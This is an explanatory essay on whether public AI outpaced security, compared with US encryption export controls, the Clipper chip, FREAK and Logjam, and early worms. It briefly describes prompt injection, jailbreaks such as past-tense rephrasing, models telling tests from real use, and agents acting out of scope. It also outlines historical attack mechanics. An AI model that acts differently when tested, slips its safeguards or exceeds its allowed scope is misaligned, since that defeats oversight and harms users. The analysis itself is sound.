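# Public access to powerful AI and the security gap: how it compares with encryption and earlier software

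## The claim that AI reached the public before its security was ready

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. It became a mass product in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. By the end of 2025, at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries. The products also gained new abilities in those years, and many can now read their users' email, browse the web and run programs.

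Critics argue that powerful AI reached the public before anyone had worked out how to protect ordinary users from attack. Defenders of wide access reply that people find flaws by using a tool, and that withholding a useful one also does harm. People had much the same argument about strong encryption, the early internet and published tools for breaking into computers, so AI can be compared with these older cases.

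### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security, but a few words are new with AI. The mail-assistant example below comes from *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Security practice | The tools, defaults, habits, standards and laws that keep a technology's ordinary users reasonably safe from attack | A phone that installs its security updates overnight |
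| Security gap | The time between a technology's wide public availability and the point where adequate security practice is normal | The years in which a home Wi-Fi router came with the same factory password for every buyer |
| Vulnerability | A flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something it should not | A shop's website shows a stranger's order to anyone who changes one digit in the address |
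| Exploit | Working code or a method that makes use of a vulnerability | A short program that tries every order number and saves the results |
| Patch | A change to software that removes a vulnerability and protects only those who install it | The update that a laptop's owner keeps postponing |
| Coordinated disclosure | Telling the maker of flawed software in private, and publishing after an agreed time or a fix | The customer who spots the order-number flaw writes to the shop first and posts about it later |
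| AI agent | An AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or running programs, as well as writing text | An assistant that finds a flight and books it |
| Prompt injection | An attack in which an AI system takes text that it reads as an instruction | Hidden text in an email gets a mail assistant to forward private messages to a stranger |
| Jailbreak | A way of asking that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should block | Someone asks for forbidden instructions in the form of a bedtime story |
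| Safety classifier | A smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful | A spam filter, but for a chatbot |
| Open-weight model | A model whose parameters (the learned numbers that make it work) anyone can download, run and change, and which nobody can recall | A model that a student runs on a laptop with the internet switched off |
| Hosted model | A model that runs on its developer's or a provider's computers, where the company can monitor use and withdraw access | ChatGPT in a web browser |
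| Export control | A law that requires a government licence before anyone may give a listed technology to foreigners | A chip maker applies for a licence before it ships to a buyer abroad |
| Head start | The period in which chosen defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have | A bank tests its own locks with a new tool a month before burglars can buy one |

### The argument and the reply

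Critics argue that AI causes damage before safeguards are in place, for three reasons. First, people adopt AI faster than security practices develop, since anyone can open a chatbot in a minute while a law or technical standard takes years. Second, competing firms gain by releasing first. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. Third, much of the harm falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as the victims of fake intimate images, so the seller has too little reason to prevent it.

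That last step also depends on attackers moving quickly, which the first three steps do not establish. A technology can spread fast with poor security and do little damage for years because nobody finds it worth attacking. How soon attackers turn up is an empirical question, and the answer could differ a good deal between technologies.

The reply to this claim starts with the limits of testing, since some flaws appear only when real people use a product. Some AI firms turned this idea into a release policy. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Those models scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable ones, so repeating the tests would not have exposed the problem. In other research, putting a harmful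 request into the past tense was enough to get around safeguards. Models can also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a clean laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

Public access also benefits users now. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, a 2026 journal article based on national surveys in the United States, respondents reported time savings equal to 1.4% of all work hours, or about half an hour in a forty-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. Delay withholds this benefit from people who never learn what they missed, and their loss does not appear in incident reports. Some of these people are defenders, who may be waiting for a tool while attackers find a substitute. Bengio and colleagues consider it still uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and they add that rules made too early can entrench measures that do not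 work.

Both sides accept that products ship with flaws. They disagree about who should bear the burden of finding them, and whether developers can fix them faster than attackers can exploit them.

### How fast people took up AI

The most recent American figures come from a quarterly survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. In the second quarter of 2026, 61.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, 2026).

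Comparing that adoption with older technologies requires a start date for each. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (St. Louis Fed, 2024), by the same economists, uses the first mass-market version of each technology: the IBM PC in August 1981, the internet's opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. The personal computer had reached 20% of adults after three years, and the internet about 20% after two. The computer took about twelve years to get near 40%, the internet about five, and AI under two. After three and a half years, AI adoption is now close to the 66% that the personal computer had after twenty.

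AI's rapid spread was partly to be expected. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* found that the time a successful technology takes to reach 70% of American households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000, though AI is probably spreading faster than that trend suggests. People can use a chatbot on a phone they already own, with no new wiring and often without paying.

User counts also overstate how heavily people use AI. Nearly 90% of users use the tools weekly but only a quarter do so daily, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026). Estimates of use at work depend on whether firms or individuals are surveyed. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reported that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while about 41% of people said they used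 generative AI for work. Some of the difference arises because most firms are small. Another part may come from employees using tools that their employer never adopted and that no company security policy covers. Bengio and colleagues think adoption probably remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

So the first half of the critics' first step holds, at least for the United States. But people dispute the second half, which is about security practice, and adoption curves don't measure that.

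### Why a sensible firm ships early

Steps two and three are older than AI. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), a paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, is their standard statement. It attributes insecurity at least as much to bad incentives as to bad technology.

Anderson began with three features of markets for information technology. A product is worth more to each user when more people use it. The first copy costs a great deal and further copies cost almost nothing, so the revenue of a firm that competes on price alone falls towards zero. Customers who have bought add-ons and learned a system find it expensive to switch. All three features favour a single dominant firm, so arriving early can decide which firm wins. This makes what Anderson called the Microsoft philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", commercially rational.

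Anderson gave two reasons why Windows 95 and 98 came with so little protection. Testing takes time the firm doesn't have, and strict protection makes work harder for the outside developers whose programs attract customers. A firm in that position also pushes the cost of support, including security administration, onto users.

Anderson supports the point about harm to others by comparing banks. In the United States, when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered widespread fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had less fraud. Anderson also uses the economist Hal Varian's example that people might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but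 hardly $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon.

Anderson's argument fits AI's cost structure, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but lock-in looks weaker. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nine of which let customers choose among models from different companies. Yet nearly all 30 run on just three families of models. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents also tend to leave the guardrails to the customer, much as Anderson would have predicted.

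Anderson also made a calculation that bears on the reply. Suppose a product has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one flaw a year. A defender who tests for ten million hours in that year will find about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only 1%. (The paper gives 100,000 and 10%, which are ten times what its assumptions imply; the correct figures make the defender's position worse.) Finding flaws through use protects people when there are few flaws, or when one repair removes many related ones, as a new compiler might. Otherwise, it can go on for years without stopping a patient attacker. Hundreds of millions of AI users put in far more than ten million hours, but that helps only if they notice what went wrong and have somewhere to report it.

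### What the readiness surveys measure

The usual evidence for a security gap in AI is a survey of managers, and critics most often quote Deloitte's figure of 21%. In January 2026, SecurityBrief UK's *AI agents race ahead of governance, security & trust* (2026) gave this as the share of organisations with "robust governance or oversight" of their agents. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) makes a more modest claim. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025, and 21% reported having a "mature" model for governing autonomous agents. Respondents were assessing their own organisations, and nobody inspected their systems. According to SecurityBrief UK, a quarter of the companies did not use agents at all, and a company without agents can lack a mature model for governing them without being in danger.

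A later poll avoids that last problem. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) surveyed 501 American leaders between April and June 2026, all at companies that were at least piloting agents. Of these, 39% felt prepared on risk, security and governance. The questions differed, so the rise from the earlier poll's 21% isn't a trend. Fewer leaders in the Deloitte poll felt prepared in their workforce (25%) or business processes (21%) than in security. Companies seem generally unready for a new technology, and there is little sign that security in particular has fallen behind.

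Other surveys from 2026 vary in the strength of their evidence. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported on a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, but few managers would be likely to tell a pollster that their controls need no improvement. Answers about particular facts deserve more weight. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off and 49% can audit every action an agent takes. SC Media's *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses* (2026) describes a poll by ISACA, a professional body, in which 56% could not say how quickly they could switch off an AI system during an attack. The survey covered by Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, asked about events, though these could range from a stray calendar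 entry to a leak.

Many such surveys come from companies that sell products to address the problems they report. Splunk, a security vendor, ran the survey in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026). Delinea, which sells identity controls, commissioned research reporting that 90% of organisations press their security teams to loosen such controls. Biometric Update's *Pressure to adopt AI has led to critical security gaps for enterprises* covered that finding alongside news of a Delinea product. The vendors' commercial interest doesn't make their results false, and self-reports can also understate the risk. In a survey by another vendor, Cequence Security, nearly every enterprise believed its agents had the right limits, but only a third had checked (*AI governance gap*).

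The agent index is better evidence because it is based on documents rather than impressions. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Eighteen had a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) or another reporting channel, so more than half have the channels that the reply depends on. Business and browser agents, which run with the least supervision, had the least documentation. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* notes that only four of 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

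The index measures only whether an outsider can check a company's testing. It did not involve testing any products, and a company may run careful tests without publishing them.

Bengio and colleagues reach a similar position by different reasoning. They find that safeguards are improving and that it has become harder to draw harmful answers out of models. But evidence on how well risk management works in practice remains limited, partly because few incidents are reported. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, largely agrees. It calls current practice for agents "early but evolving" and says that many problems lack standard tests. It also recommends controls that security engineers have used for decades, such as giving a program access only to what it needs, which suggests that at least part of any gap lies in applying known methods.

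### When a gap opens and when it closes

A security gap is a period of time, and none of these figures shows when anything happened. The gap begins when ordinary people can get a technology without special skill or permission. Rapid adoption alone does not show that a gap exists. There must also be attacks that work against people using the product as supplied, and showing that the gap was harmful requires recorded damage as well.

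It is harder to date when a gap closes. A gap has closed when the attacks that defined it mostly fail against somebody who has taken no special trouble, because the protection is on by default or a law or standard obliges the seller to provide it. Releasing a patch doesn't close a gap, since the patch does nothing for people who never install it, and neither does a guideline that only the best-run companies follow. Good evidence would be the share of users who have the protection, independent tests, or a lasting fall in successful attacks, whereas managers' confidence is poor evidence. The gap is still open if the damage stops only because attackers have moved on to something more profitable.

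Four dates describe each case: when the technology became widely available, when the first serious damage occurred, when the first workable remedy appeared, and when most users had that remedy. AI agents had not reached the fourth date by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found documented defences against prompt injection for seven of 30 agents.

The dates can also be used to test the reply. If wide use closes security gaps, the repairs should fix flaws that users and outside researchers found, and the third and fourth dates should be close together. Holding a technology back could have helped only if defenders used the extra time.

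## Strong encryption and US export controls, 1976 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Unlike in the other cases, the technology itself protected people, and the US government spent years trying to slow its spread. People who sent letters, card numbers and business plans over networks without encryption were at risk. Critics of the June 2026 US export order against the AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 often compare it with the export controls on encryption.

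### How strangers can share a secret

Until the 1970s, sender and receiver needed the same secret key, so they first had to find a safe way to share it. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, explained why this could not work on a large network. Each pair of users would need its own key, and n users form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million users would need about 500 billion keys. A firm that wanted to write to a new customer would also have to wait for a courier to deliver the key. Diffie and Hellman complained that the solution of security problems "lags well behind" the rest of communications technology.

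They proposed giving each person two linked keys. Suppose Alice wants to write to Bob, whom she has never met:

1. Bob's computer generates a public key and a private key.
2. Bob publishes the public key in a directory and keeps the private key secret.
3. Alice looks up Bob's public key and encrypts her message with it.
4. Bob decrypts the message with the private key. Nobody else can, including Alice.

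Bob can also use the keys in reverse to create a digital signature. He transforms a message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that it came from him.

This works only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one in any reasonable time. Diffie and Hellman left open how best to achieve that. In 1977 three mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, found a method now called RSA. In a toy version, Bob multiplies two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and publishes the product, 55, together with the number 3. To send the number 7, Alice cubes it to get 343, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 13. Bob raises 13 to the power of his private number, 27, divides by 55 and recovers 7 as the remainder.

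An eavesdropper who can split 55 into 5 and 11 can also find Bob's private number, which leaves a remainder of 1 when it is multiplied by 3 and divided by 4 × 10. Real keys use primes that are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to split their product. Because RSA is slow, most software uses it only to send a short key for a faster conventional cipher, which encrypts the message.

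### Why a cipher counted as a munition

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of encryption were armies and governments. The State Department therefore listed every cipher as a munition, on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005), an exporter needed a separate licence for each sale, had to name the final customer, and could wait weeks or months for an answer. The department could refuse even when the buyer could easily get something similar elsewhere.

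This system made less sense once banks and businesses began to connect their computers. Officials tried to separate military from civilian ciphers by strength, but a bank that moves a billion dollars needs a cipher as strong as the one that protects a top-secret message.

The NSA first tried to control cryptography research. It hoped a committee would recommend legal limits, but the committee proposed only that authors submit their papers voluntarily. Export law gave the government more influence, including inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions of a product was expensive, and it also made clear to foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Many firms therefore sold the version with weaker encryption to everybody.

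The government had two different reasons for wanting this. The police feared losing wiretaps. A classified 1992 FBI report, quoted by Jarvis and Martin in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, warned of "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". Intelligence agencies intercept so many messages that their equipment must select which ones to keep in a fraction of a second. If many people encrypt, encrypted messages no longer stand out and this sorting fails, even if the agency could break any single message. The NSA therefore had reason to slow the ordinary use of even fairly weak encryption.

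The NSA seems to have accepted the usual objection to export controls, that criminals would get strong encryption anyway. Stewart Baker, its chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency knew terrorists could write their own encryption programs. It would have been satisfied if no company with revenue above $10 million a year wrote one, because it expected smaller developers to make mistakes it could exploit. The aim, then, was to keep strong encryption out of the products most people used, which is easier than keeping it from everyone.

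### What a few more bits are worth

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, the leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two approved ciphers could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys and the work of trying them all.

A machine built in 1998 to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's standard cipher since 1977, tested roughly 90 billion keys a second. At that rate, an attacker who could only try every key would need the following times.

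| Key length | Where it mattered | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Quick export approval from 1992 | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | International limit for mass-market products, 1998 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 430,000 years |
| 128 bits | What customers expected by the late 1990s | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 120 billion billion years |

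On average, the attacker finds the key after trying half of the possibilities. Few people had such a machine. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer in 1992 needed about a month to break a 40-bit key, so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years to break a 56-bit one. A month of protection might be enough for information that soon goes out of date, but hardly for product plans or personnel records.

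### PGP and the Zimmermann investigation

In January 1991 Senator Joe Biden added a passage to a draft anti-terrorism bill saying that communications companies should make sure the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed. The proposal did not become law, but it prompted a programmer named Philip Zimmermann to speed up his work on an encryption program for email. He released the program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), for free that year, with keys far longer than the export rules permitted.

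Americans could legally share PGP with one another. But the government treated posting software on the internet as an export, and copies soon turned up abroad. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, two months before the White House announced its own encryption plan. Jarvis and Martin have no direct evidence but think officials may have wanted to eliminate a rival to that plan. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 and gave no reason.

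Diffie and Landau suspect that a book was part of the reason. MIT Press had printed PGP's source code in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not challenge the book, presumably because the First Amendment protects the press. An engineer named Phil Karn had already shown in 1994 that the government treated printed code differently from code on a disk. The State Department let him export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a floppy disk with the same code.

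PGP's own company later used printed source code to get around the export controls. Hoffman (2020), in *The History of Code is Free Speech*, recalls preparing a box of printed source code in 1997, which an acquaintance sent abroad by courier. Export officials investigated and concluded that selling a book was legal.

### The Clipper chip

The White House announced its plan in April 1993. It wanted Americans to have encryption much stronger than DES, in a chip called Clipper, while the government kept a way in. This arrangement is called key escrow, because somebody else holds a copy of the key. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, gives an insider's account of how it worked on a telephone call:

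1. The two telephones agree on a fresh 80-bit key for the call.
2. Each chip sends a 128-bit block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field. It holds the chip's serial number (32 bits), the call's key in encrypted form (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), which is a short number for detecting errors. The chip encrypts the whole block with a key that all Clipper chips share.
3. The receiving chip tests the checksum and refuses to decrypt the call if it is wrong.
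4. Police with legal authority record the call, open the block and read the serial number. Two government agencies each hold half of that chip's own key, and the police ask both for their halves.
5. The police combine the halves, recover the call's key and listen.

A panel of outside experts examined Skipjack, the secret cipher inside the chip. They concluded that it would take 36 years for the cost of breaking it by trying every key to fall to what breaking DES cost then. The figure follows from Skipjack's key being 24 bits longer than DES's, if the cost of computing halves every 18 months.

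Matt Blaze, then a researcher at the telephone company AT&T, found the weak point in 1994 using a test card from the NSA. The receiving chip did not have the other chip's own key, so it could not check whether the block contained the call's key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore feed made-up blocks to a chip until one passed, which took about that many attempts. The other telephone would accept that block and Skipjack would fully protect the call, but the police would recover nothing useful from the block.

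NIST (1994), the federal standards institute, replied that Clipper still met its basic goal. It pointed out that most Americans had almost no privacy on the telephone, and that no other technology offered them strong protection while preserving lawful wiretaps. This reply has some merit, since the flaw didn't expose honest callers to eavesdroppers, and a criminal with the skill to exploit it could have used PGP instead. But the fact that criminals could use PGP also counts against a voluntary scheme whose purpose was to catch them.

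Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a sound checksum, because a store of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves and Clipper required special hardware when software could encrypt for almost nothing. Only AT&T ever sold a complete Clipper product, a telephone attachment that cost over $1,000. The public disliked the idea too. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by advocates of strong encryption, reports that only two of 320 comments sent to the standards institute were favourable.

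Later versions let private companies hold the keys, and the government offered looser export rules to firms that cooperated, but these failed too. Jarvis and Martin interviewed about a dozen people from both sides and concluded that the decisive pressure came from Microsoft and other firms, which argued that foreigners would not buy products with a US government backdoor. The sample is small, and the interviewees were recalling events from over twenty years earlier. Baker still doubts the industry's argument and told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at it.

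### Bernstein and the question of code as speech

US export rules allowed the export of hash functions, which compute a short fingerprint of a file, but not of ciphers. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, thought this was silly and wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned a hash function into a cipher. After failing for several years to get permission to publish it, Bernstein sued the State Department over the rules in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

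Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. She later held that the government therefore could not require people to get a licence before publishing it. The obvious objection is that code, unlike a pamphlet, also makes a machine do something. An appeals court sided with Bernstein in 1999 but withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed the rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. A judge in Washington had meanwhile dismissed Karn's similar claim, so the courts never settled the question.

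People who were in government at the time disagree about how much the lawsuits mattered. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, told Jarvis and Martin that the rulings were the main reason key escrow collapsed. Bruce McConnell, who helped run the White House's committee on encryption, recalled that the rulings were never treated as important in policy briefings.

### How the rules came apart, 1996 to 2000

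In November 1996, President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce Department control, and many of the same officials moved with it. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let the government recover keys. The government dropped that condition in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

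The administration had one late success in 1998, when it persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls (and later added intrusion software to its list), to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Then a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led interception network, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. European governments became much less willing to limit encryption.

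Congress was also pressing for change. A bill to free encryption exports had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority, and had passed five committees by 1999. On 16 September 1999, before the House could vote, the White House agreed to loosen the controls, which let it decide the details itself.

The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review, which was supposed to take thirty days. People who published free source code only had to notify the government. Sales to foreign governments and exports of equipment for protecting large communications networks remained controlled. Diffie and Landau, who had opposed the old rules, call this a clever compromise, since American intelligence most wanted to intercept national communications networks.

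### What the delay achieved

Diffie and Landau think export controls prevented widespread encryption for about forty of the policy's fifty years. The 1990s are harder to judge. In 1993 an industry group counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. By June 1999, researchers at George Washington University had found more than 500 foreign companies that made or sold encryption, in nearly 70 countries, with products about as good as American ones.

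Such counts show what a determined buyer could get, but the NSA was more concerned with what everyone else had. Kehl and colleagues take the counts as evidence that the controls had stopped working, but by the NSA's measure they worked for much of the decade, because large firms kept shipping weak or stripped-down encryption abroad and often at home. Nobody outside the agencies can say how much useful intelligence the policy produced.

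The time gained did little to protect ordinary users. The government planned to use it to establish key escrow, but no version was widely adopted. Blaze adds that engineers were laying the foundations of the web in those years, and that the security they included or left out has affected everyone since.

The harm police feared was slow to appear. Blaze cites the official report on American wiretaps for 2010. Of the 3,194 wiretaps it lists, investigators encountered encryption in six, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often get the unencrypted text from a computer or a company that held it. These figures omit foreign intelligence, and police may not seek wiretaps they expect to fail. Many messages in 2010 were also unencrypted, so we can learn little from the report about a world where nearly all messages are encrypted.

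Estimates of the cost to business are no more certain. A 1998 study projected that American firms would lose $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, but the controls ended before anyone could check that projection. Kehl and colleagues credit the victory of strong encryption with helping to start the internet economy, but the companies they name, Amazon, eBay and PayPal, all began before the January 2000 rules.

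### The export ciphers return in 2015

One harm from the export controls took fifteen years to become apparent. To comply with the old rules, engineers had built "export-grade" modes into the software that encrypts web traffic. A browser and a website could fall back on these modes if one of them supported nothing better. When the rules changed, many programmers left the modes in place.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploits the weak encryption keys US rules had required in exported software. The attacker must first intercept the connection between the victim and the website, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi network.

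1. The victim's browser asks the website for a normal, strong connection.
2. The attacker changes the request so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
3. The website answers with a 512-bit RSA key, which is weak enough to break.
4. The browser accepts the key because of a bug, although it never asked for one.
5. The attacker splits the 512-bit number into its two primes, as in the example with 55, and can then read and alter the traffic.

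Step 5 can be slow because it doesn't have to happen during the visit, as Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) explains. Websites usually kept the same export-grade key until somebody restarted the server, which seldom happened, so an attacker could break the key once and use it for a long time. Researchers did this to the NSA's public website for about $100, though it gave them no access to the agency's internal network.

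An internet scan by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that 36.7% of encrypted web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted export-grade RSA on 3 March. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) puts the total number of sites with such certificates at about 14 million, so roughly five million were exposed. The share was lower among the million most popular domains, at 9.6%. Within about a week, the overall share had fallen to 6.5%, but the share among popular domains had fallen only to 8.5%.

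Logjam, which followed in May, targets the other common way to agree on a key, the one Diffie and Hellman invented. It relies on a flaw in the web's encryption standard, so a browser without FREAK's bug could still be vulnerable. Most of the work in breaking such a connection depends on a large prime number that many servers share. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 82% of vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computing on that prime, they could break individual connections in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable.

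Both attacks were demonstrations by researchers, so the figures measure exposure and not theft. Kehl and colleagues blame the export rules directly. The rules explain why the weak modes existed, but software makers had been legally free to remove them for fifteen years.

### Legal, free and hard to use

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) tested whether ordinary people could use PGP, which had by then been available for eight years. They chose PGP 5.0 because it had an attractive, modern graphical interface. Their twelve participants were experienced email users with at least some college education, and none could explain public-key encryption beforehand. Each played a political campaign volunteer who had to sign and encrypt the candidate's secret itinerary and email it to five colleagues. They had 90 minutes and the manuals, and a researcher posing as the colleagues replied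 to their emails.

Only four of the twelve succeeded. Three sent the secret without any encryption, and one of them believed the program had encrypted it. Seven encrypted the message with their own public key, so their colleagues couldn't read it. Another made new keys for all five colleagues. Most had found the right buttons but had not understood that a sender needs the recipient's public key, the central idea of the method.

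Twelve people are too few for a reliable success rate, but the test was lenient in some ways, since the participants knew they were supposed to encrypt and got hints when they went wrong. Later software did not solve the problem. BuzzFeed News described a 2015 follow-up in which nine pairs of users failed with a newer PGP tool, and only one of those pairs managed to exchange public keys.

Encryption spread on the web because users had to do almost nothing. The website's operator switches it on, and the browser handles the keys. Encryption in transit became widespread between roughly 2010 and 2015, according to a law article whose abstract Schneier (2026) reposted. Kehl and colleagues emphasise Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance in June 2013, which damaged trust in American technology companies and pushed several of them to encrypt by default. The non-profit Let's Encrypt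 then made free certificates available to everyone from the end of 2015, removing a cost that had deterred smaller sites. By early 2017, about half of the pages loaded in Firefox used an encrypted connection.

If the gap began in 1995, when the internet opened to commercial traffic, it lasted about twenty years. Export controls were in force for only the first five. They may also have slowed adoption in later years by shaping early software, but for most of the twenty years strong encryption was legal and many websites had not turned it on.

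## Three generations of internet worms and what each one changed, 1988 to today

Owners of networked computers installed patches about as slowly as website operators turned on encryption, but their delay is easier to measure because a worm eventually reaches most unprotected machines. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without human help. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, distinguishes worms from viruses, which attach themselves to other programs and run only when someone runs those programs.

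For four of the six worms below, the software's maker had released a patch before the worm appeared.

| Worm | Way in | Fix available | Worm began | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | Two software flaws, weak passwords, trusted logins | 3 November 1988, for some systems | 2 November 1988 | Perhaps 1,000 to 6,000 |
| Code Red | Flaw in Microsoft's web server | 26 June 2001 | 12 July 2001 | 359,000 in a day |
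| Slammer | Flaw in Microsoft's database software | July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | At least 75,000 |
| Blaster | Flaw in Windows itself | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | At least 100,000, probably millions |
| Conficker | Flaw in Windows itself | 23 October 2008 | 21 November 2008 | Millions |
| Mirai | Factory passwords on home devices | None for many devices | August 2016 | About 600,000 at its peak |

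### How a worm spreads

Most of these worms repeated a short cycle:

1. An infected computer picks an internet address, often at random.
2. It sends a message to that address. If a computer with the right flaw is there, the message lets the worm run commands on it.
3. The worm copies itself across.
4. Both computers go back to step 1.

Suppose each infected computer tries *s* addresses a second, and *N* of the *A* possible addresses belong to vulnerable machines. Early on, each infected computer infects *sN/A* others a second, and the number of infections doubles every 0.69 × *A/(sN)* seconds (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Doubling the scanning rate therefore speeds up early growth as much as doubling the number of vulnerable machines. Growth slows later, as more attempts reach machines that are already infected.

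### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to cause widespread trouble on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and laboratories.

The worm had several ways in. One was a buffer overflow, a type of flaw that later worms also exploited. A common program for looking up other users set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request and never checked the length. The worm sent 536 bytes. The excess overwrote the part of memory that held the location of the computer's next instruction, so the computer ran the worm's instructions instead. Another way in was a mail program's testing feature, which many sites had left switched on. It let a sender put commands where the recipient's address should go. The worm also guessed passwords, starting with the user's own name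 and then trying a list of 432 words. Once inside, it could often move to neighbouring machines, because users had set their computers to accept logins from one another without a password.

The worm destroyed no files, but its copies piled up. Each copy was supposed to check whether another was already running, so that one of them could quit. One copy in seven skipped this check, and some machines ran so many copies that they could do nothing else.

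Volunteers quickly worked out how to stop the worm. Programmers at Berkeley sent out a first patch before six the next morning, and most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the attack began. Getting the news to people was harder. A friend of Morris's at Harvard had posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm at 3:34 that first morning, but the overloaded network took more than a day to deliver them. Spafford's machines at Purdue University were so busy that he could not read the warnings. He suspected a hardware fault and asked for a restart. Many sites disconnected themselves for safety, which also cut them off from the patches.

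The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is a guess. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced it to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Somebody applied that rate to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users around the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

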